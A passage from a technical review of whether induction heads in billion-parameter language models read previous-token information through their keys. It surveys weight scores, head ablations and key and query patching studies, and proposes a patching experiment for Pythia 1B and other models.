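Song and colleagues applied each edit to the quarter of all heads with the highest induction attention. Copying accuracy fell slightly when these heads' keys could read only the bridge subspace, and sharply when the keys could read everything except that subspace. Results were similar when the models had to copy words in capitals, solve the John and Mary task or infer categories from examples.

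Unlike the scores, these experiments ran the edited models on text, with all their MLP layers and normalisation in place. The "keep" result is more informative because it shows that a small part of the stream carries nearly all the information the keys use for copying. The "remove" edit removes the directions the keys read most strongly, which would probably harm the heads regardless of which component wrote to those directions. Neither edit separates the output of previous-token heads from anything else in the same subspace, such as the output of an MLP layer.

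The shuffling result makes it harder to identify a particular sender from the weights. If ten previous-token heads write in the same directions, they will all match the same induction head, even if one of them has most of the effect on real text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also notes redundancy in the connections between these two kinds of heads.

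These measures also cover only the keys, so they can't detect Q-composition. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) offers some evidence about the query side. It splits each vector in the residual stream into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the text, which divides the attention score into separate terms. In induction heads, the term that combines the text parts of the query and key accounted for attention to the token to be copied. Pointer arithmetic would instead use the term that combines the text part of the query with the position part of the key, because the location of the earlier copy varies with the text. The result favours token matching, although a smaller pointer term could still be present.

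### Correcting for the layers in between

A score can account for the intervening layers by first estimating how they change the earlier head's output. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) developed such a score while studying why persuasive text changes models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The receiving heads weren't induction heads, but they work similarly, copying whichever answer option they attend to.

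For each receiving head, the researchers fitted one query direction and one key direction that together best reproduced its actual attention scores. Adding the key direction, $u_k$, to the key at the end of an option made the model choose that option more often, so this direction causally affects where the head attends.

Next, they estimated how a small change in an earlier head's output alters what the receiving head reads at the same token. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian, which they averaged over 7,813 positions in Wikipedia text. This matrix $A$ includes the responses of the layers in between and the effect of normalisation. The corrected score is

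$$\frac{\lVert u_k^\top A\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert A\,W_{OV}\rVert_F}.$$

In the earlier example, $A$ is $I+J$. The corrected score is then 0.71 in the case where the plain score is 0.

Finally, Sun and colleagues compared the score with patching. They ran each model on a persuasive passage and on a version that no longer named the wrong answer, then swapped the attention output at the answer options, one layer at a time. Swaps several layers before the receiving head had the largest effects, and the corrected scores were high in broadly the same layers. Swaps in the layers immediately before the head had little effect.

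This is encouraging, but the comparison concerns regions of the network and doesn't test whether the score ranks individual senders correctly. Averaging is also a limitation, because if an MLP layer passes on a signal in some texts and cancels it in others, the average Jacobian describes neither case well.

The researchers also tested whether rotary embeddings matter for these heads. When they removed the rotations, each head still attended most to the same answer option in 94–100% of prompts. The answer options are close together near the end of the prompt, so rotation affects them similarly. Ignoring the rotations may be less safe for an induction head, which has to choose between positions anywhere in the text.

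### Where scores and patches cover the same heads

The two methods are best compared on induction heads in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues traced the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 to heads 4.11 and 2.2. For their weight edits, Song and colleagues kept only heads from pairs with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, up to ten of each kind. Head 4.11 comes first on their list of previous-token heads, which seems to be ordered by score. This fits the idea that the head's signal is spread over many directions, which the diagonal score adds up but the search for a single dominant component misses.

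Head 2.2 isn't on the list. It is one of the model's two strongest previous-token heads, so it must have been excluded for its diagonal scores rather than its attention. Those scores must have been too low, either in absolute terms or compared with those of other heads. This may be because three MLP layers and two attention layers lie between 2.2 and 5.5. Path patching can detect a signal that the MLP layers transform on the way, but the diagonal score only detects a signal that arrives in its original form.

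The list also contains previous-token heads that can't send information to any of the selected induction heads. Head 9.3 is in the same layer as the latest of the ten selected induction heads, and heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. The selections for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Pythia 7B include previous-token heads that may well write in the shared directions but come after every selected induction head.

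Outside GPT-2 small, the comparisons involve other kinds of heads or much smaller models, such as Singh and colleagues' two-layer model and the masked diffusion models in Catruna and Radoi's *Induction in Both Directions* (2026).

None of these studies compares a weight score with the effect of patching one previous-token head into the keys of induction heads in models with billions of parameters. Even in GPT-2 small, nobody appears to have made the equivalent comparison for queries, between the duplicate-token heads' weight scores and Wang and colleagues' null result.

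The corrected score would suit both comparisons because it applies to signals that stay at one token, and each sender writes at the token where the induction head computes the key or query it feeds. An experimenter could score every earlier head for the key and query inputs, patch the same heads into those inputs, and check whether the scores and the patching effects rank the heads in the same order.

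## Interventions on induction heads in models of a billion parameters and more

Most causal experiments on induction heads in large models remove whole heads. This can show which heads a model needs for induction, but not whether a previous-token head acts through the induction head's keys. Song and colleagues instead edited weights to restrict what the keys could read, but they didn't isolate the effect of any one earlier head. Other researchers have patched keys and queries separately in a model with eight billion parameters, though in heads that have a different function.

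### What the early evidence covered

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour partly because analysing weights is much harder in models with MLP layers. Heads in their 13-billion-parameter model passed the behavioural test, but they ran the knockouts that support their causal claims in small models. For large models, they rate the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as medium, based on correlational and mechanistic evidence. They also rate the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as medium, but that evidence is only correlational.

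"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that since many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. This is reasonable, but a large model could keep the same behaviour while changing how the induction head finds its match, and a smooth curve of behavioural scores wouldn't reveal the change.

### Removing the previous-token heads

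Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested whether Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE need their previous-token heads for induction. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. Each of the 2,000 test texts contained a random pair A B surrounded by filler and ended with a second A, so the correct next token was B.

Xu selected heads whose strongest pattern was attention to the previous token, at least 100 times the baseline for other positions. Setting these heads' outputs to zero eliminated nearly all the correct answers.

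| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 8 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Xu interprets this as the standard mechanism and cites Olsson and colleagues for the link through the keys. The experiment itself is weak evidence for it.

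One problem is that the models were rarely right even with all their heads intact. OLMo 1B answered 20 of the 2,000 texts correctly, and removing random heads raised this to 44. When B is barely the top prediction in a few texts, a modest drop in its logit could make every answer wrong. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a slightly weaker induction mechanism from one that has stopped working. The average logit of B would be more informative. Xu lists it among the study's measures but reports only accuracy for this comparison.

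The texts may explain the low accuracy, since a single earlier A B is weak evidence that the text will repeat. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), an exploratory tutorial for the Penzai software library, used 20 random digits followed by an exact copy. The model gave the correct digit a probability of about 5–10% in the original sequence, but 80–100% after the first four digits of the copy. The tutorial suggests that some circuit may suppress the induction heads until there is evidence of copying.

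The random controls are also doubtful. In all three models, their accuracy is identical to the figure Xu reports for another experiment, which removed only three or four induction heads. If Xu reused the controls from that experiment, they involved fewer heads and probably different layers. Even so, removing random heads from OLMoE lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the previous-token heads.

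In Pythia 1B, the effect of removing random heads depends heavily on which heads are drawn. The original draw for a larger control, matched to a set of 11 induction heads, gave an accuracy of 36.05%, nine times that of the intact model. Xu repeated the control with eight new draws, and accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation.

Even with better controls and a higher baseline, removing a whole head wouldn't establish K-composition, because it cuts every path from that head to later components. The induction head could fail because its key no longer carries information about the previous token, because its query has lost information about the preceding context, or because a component that supports copying has lost its input.

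Some of the removed heads can't have supplied the relevant keys. OLMo 1B's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, after the two heads in layers 2 and 4 that account for nearly all its induction. In OLMo and OLMoE, the sets of previous-token heads and induction heads also partly overlap, so removing the previous-token heads removed some induction heads too. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, and its strongest previous-token head, 3.5, is one layer before induction head 4.4, which makes that pair a good candidate for a direct test.

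### Removing one sender in Qwen2.5

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing a single link. They removed one previous-token head from Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how this affected the attention of an induction head in the next layer.

The texts repeat the same tokens in several orders, so the correct next token depends on more than the current one. Suppose a text contains E A B and D A F, and later E A. Both B and F have followed A, but only B followed an A that came after E. As the text went on, some induction heads, mostly in later layers, came to attend more to the token from the matching context. Others attended about equally to all the tokens that had followed the current one.

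The researchers also tried ordinary sentences. One mentions San Antonio and San Francisco, describes seeing the Alamo, and ends with "San". An induction head that had adapted to context in the artificial texts attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a head that had not adapted attended to both about equally.

Previous-token head 13.4 is one layer before induction head 14.3. With 13.4 removed, head 14.3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the ones from the right context.

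The induction pattern did not disappear, so either 13.4 is not the only source of the previous token in 14.3's keys, or 14.3 has another way to find its match. Other previous-token heads probably supply the same signal. Song and colleagues found that such heads write in shared directions, which makes this plausible, and Qwen's rotary embeddings make a pointer less likely. However, the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution through the query.

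The loss of context could also come from the query, the key or both. For the induction head to prefer B over F, its query at the final A has to carry the preceding token, and its key at B has to carry the token two places back. Head 13.4 could supply the query's information by copying from E to the final A. It could also supply the key's by copying from the earlier A to B, if an earlier layer had already stored E at that A. Removing 13.4 everywhere disrupts both. Patching its output only into the key at B, and then only into the query at the final A, would show which one matters.

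Saanum and colleagues repeated part of the study in four other models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They also removed larger groups of heads that carried information about context, which worsened both the models' predictions and the induction heads' selection of context. These tests, too, removed whole heads.

### Compensation between induction heads

A key patch can also appear to have no effect because other induction heads do the same job. The Gemma tutorial shows this redundancy by disabling heads, making them attend only to the start token, as many of them already do when there is nothing to copy. Disabling ten candidate induction heads badly damaged the model's ability to repeat digits. With the four critical heads disabled (one in block 20 and three in block 21), the model failed, but restoring any one of them let it copy the digits again.

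Gradients taken from the intact model showed almost none of the ten heads' effect, suggesting that slightly weakening any one of them would hardly matter. When all ten were disabled, however, restoring a small fraction of head 21.2 raised the log-probability of the correct digits at a rate of 1.75 per whole head. A single head had a large effect when the other nine were disabled and a negligible one when they were working.

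If an experimenter corrupted the keys of just one of the four critical heads, the other three could still copy the right digit. The experimenter therefore has to patch all four together to measure the effect on the answer.

It is tempting to assume that compensation grows steadily with size, but Xu's ablations of induction heads don't show a simple trend.

| Model | Total heads | Induction heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
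| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3 | 3.7% | 0.85% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.00% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 11 | 4.05% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 2 | 1.00% | 0.05% |

Induction is spread more widely across heads in Pythia 410M than in Pythia 160M, but OLMo 1B depends almost entirely on two heads for it. The number of heads may matter as well as the number of parameters, since Pythia 410M has three times as many heads as Pythia 1B. The low baselines make small differences between the models unreliable.

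When a mechanism is spread across several heads, the others don't necessarily compensate fully for the loss of one. In Pythia 410M, removing head 11.14 alone halved induction accuracy, even though this head attends mostly to the first token.

In Qwen2.5, the effect of removing induction heads may depend on model size. When Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads they had identified, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on the artificial texts. The three-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. It may have another mechanism, or the researchers may have missed some of its induction heads.

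### Evidence from training data and features

Researchers have also intervened by changing the training data, but so far only in small models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contributed most to particular heads. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, either leaving out the most influential texts or repeating them. Leaving out at most 10% of the texts delayed or weakened both induction heads and previous-token heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

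The researchers also identified influential texts for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, but retraining at that size was too expensive. Their method treats a head's query and key weights as one block because the two interact, so it doesn't isolate the keys. They leave open how to separate a text's direct effect on an induction head from its effect through a previous-token head.

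In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for chains of components that carry out a skill. They report that 74% of the connections in the induction paths also appear in the previous-token paths. When they removed the previous-token paths, the model kept its original answer on only 8% of induction texts, compared with 29% when they removed 500 random paths. This fits the standard account, but the paths don't distinguish a head's keys from its queries. The study also covers only GPT-2 small, so it provides no evidence about larger models.

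Splitting attention scores into learned features gives more specific evidence about keys. In Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Mary Sue" example, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the key feature marks the token after "Mary", as expected under key composition. Under pointer arithmetic, a query feature for a position would instead pair with a key feature for the same position.

The result identifies what the key carries in a large commercial model. But splitting the attention score into parts doesn't show what would happen if one part were removed, or which head supplied the key feature. An experimenter could delete the feature for "follows Mary" from the key alone and check whether attention moves away from "Sue", then patch the earlier heads that write this feature and check whether it disappears from the key.

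### Separate key and query patches at eight billion parameters

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched keys and queries separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. The heads they patched match a word in a question to part of an image. They aren't induction heads, but they similarly depend on the query encoding what to look for and the right key matching it.

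Each image contains four panels in a row, each showing a letter inside a shape. The question might ask for the letter inside the star. The researchers ran the model on two different images with questions about different shapes, then copied activations from one run (the source) into the other (the target). They designed the pairs so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different answer.

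Suppose the target question asks about a star and the source question about a heart. If a patch carries over the request, the target run should output the letter inside the heart in the target image. If it carries over the layout of the source image, the target run should output the letter that the target image has where the source image had the star. If it carries over both, the target run should output the letter that the target image has where the source image had the heart.

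| Input replaced | Information carried over | Share of answers as predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries of 8 heads | The requested shape | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The layout of the source image | 83.1% |
| Both sets of queries and keys | The location of the source's requested shape | 95.0% |

General damage would be unlikely to produce these particular letters. To avoid choosing heads that happened to work well on one set of examples, the researchers tested all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used 100 other pairs to decide how many heads to include, and measured the final results on 500 pairs not used in the selection. Their controls were random heads from the same layers.

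The same design would suit induction heads, but these patches replaced the keys for the whole image. A test of K-composition would have to change only the part of the keys that comes from previous-token heads.

### When several heads share their keys

Many recent models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but eight sets of keys, so four heads use each set. Replacing a key therefore affects all four heads that share it, whereas a query belongs to a single head.

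Sharing keys between heads can make keys seem more important than queries. Suppose an induction head shares its keys with three heads that do other work. A key patch lowers the logit of the correct token by 3, of which 1 comes from disrupting the induction head and 2 from disrupting the others. A query patch that disrupts only the induction head lowers the logit by 1. Comparing the totals would suggest that the key matters three times as much, although both patches disrupt the induction head equally.

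Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the shared keys unchanged and recomputing the scores of one head at a time. If $k_j$ is the original key and $\tilde k_j$ the altered one, the scores are

$$s_{ij}^{h}=q_i^{h}\cdot\tilde k_j,\qquad s_{ij}^{h'}=q_i^{h'}\cdot k_j \quad\text{for } h'\ne h .$$

Here $h$ is the head under test and $h'$ is any other head that shares its keys. This is equivalent to giving every query head its own copy of the keys and altering only one copy. The shared values do not change.

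When four query heads share a key, they can all use a signal that a previous-token head writes into it. Several of them might perform induction from that signal, so if only one head's view of the key is patched, the others could compensate. The experiment should therefore patch each head separately to measure its attention, then patch all the induction heads together to measure the effect on the model's answer.

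### An experiment that would separate the routes

Pythia 1B is a convenient place to start because its heads don't share keys, and heads 3.5 and 4.4 are an obvious pair to test. A simple experiment would remove the previous-token heads, as Xu did, but restore the induction heads' original keys. If copying returned, the damage must have come mainly through those keys; otherwise, the ablation had disrupted something else that induction needs.

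The donor test described earlier would be more precise. The experimenter could repeat a long block of random tokens, so that the model predicts the second copy well. In a shortened version, the original text is C A B D E C A and the donor text is C D B A E C A, so donor signals should move attention from B to E. For the final A, let $d$ be the attention score at E minus the score at B, before the softmax. The effect of a patch is then

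$$r=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{donor}}-d_{\text{original}}} .$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as running the whole donor text.

One patch would insert the previous-token heads' donor outputs at B and E only into the induction head's keys. Another would insert the donor outputs of all the duplicate-token heads at the final A only into its query. Suppose $d$ is −4 in the original run and 4 in the donor run. If the key patch changes $d$ to 2, then $r=6/8=0.75$. If the query patch changes it to −3.2, then $r=0.8/8=0.1$. In this example, most of the match depends on the previous-token signal in the keys, and the duplicate-token signal in the query contributes a little. The remaining 0.15 could come from other senders or from an interaction between the two inputs.

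The experimenter should first patch the previous-token heads as a group, because any one of them may have substitutes, and then one by one to find the main senders. Replacing the whole key at B and E would show how much of the key's effect the group doesn't account for. The experimenter could run each patch twice, once with the MLP layers between sender and receiver held fixed and once with them recomputing. A larger effect in the second run would mean those layers help carry the signal.

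Patching the keys of all the induction heads together should then make the model predict E instead of B. Repeating this with several random sets of sending heads, matched by layer and number, would avoid relying on a single draw.

The next models to test should include Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with the one-head correction wherever heads share keys. Qwen2.5-1.5B would be especially useful because head 14.3 kept its basic induction pattern without head 13.4. The distance between the two copies in the text should also vary, since a model might use different routes for nearby and distant matches. Penzai's Gemma code could be adapted for these tests because it already controls which run a later head's queries, keys and values read from. If the key patch redirected most induction heads in several model families and the query patch had little effect, that would be direct evidence that the small-model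 mechanism also operates at this scale.
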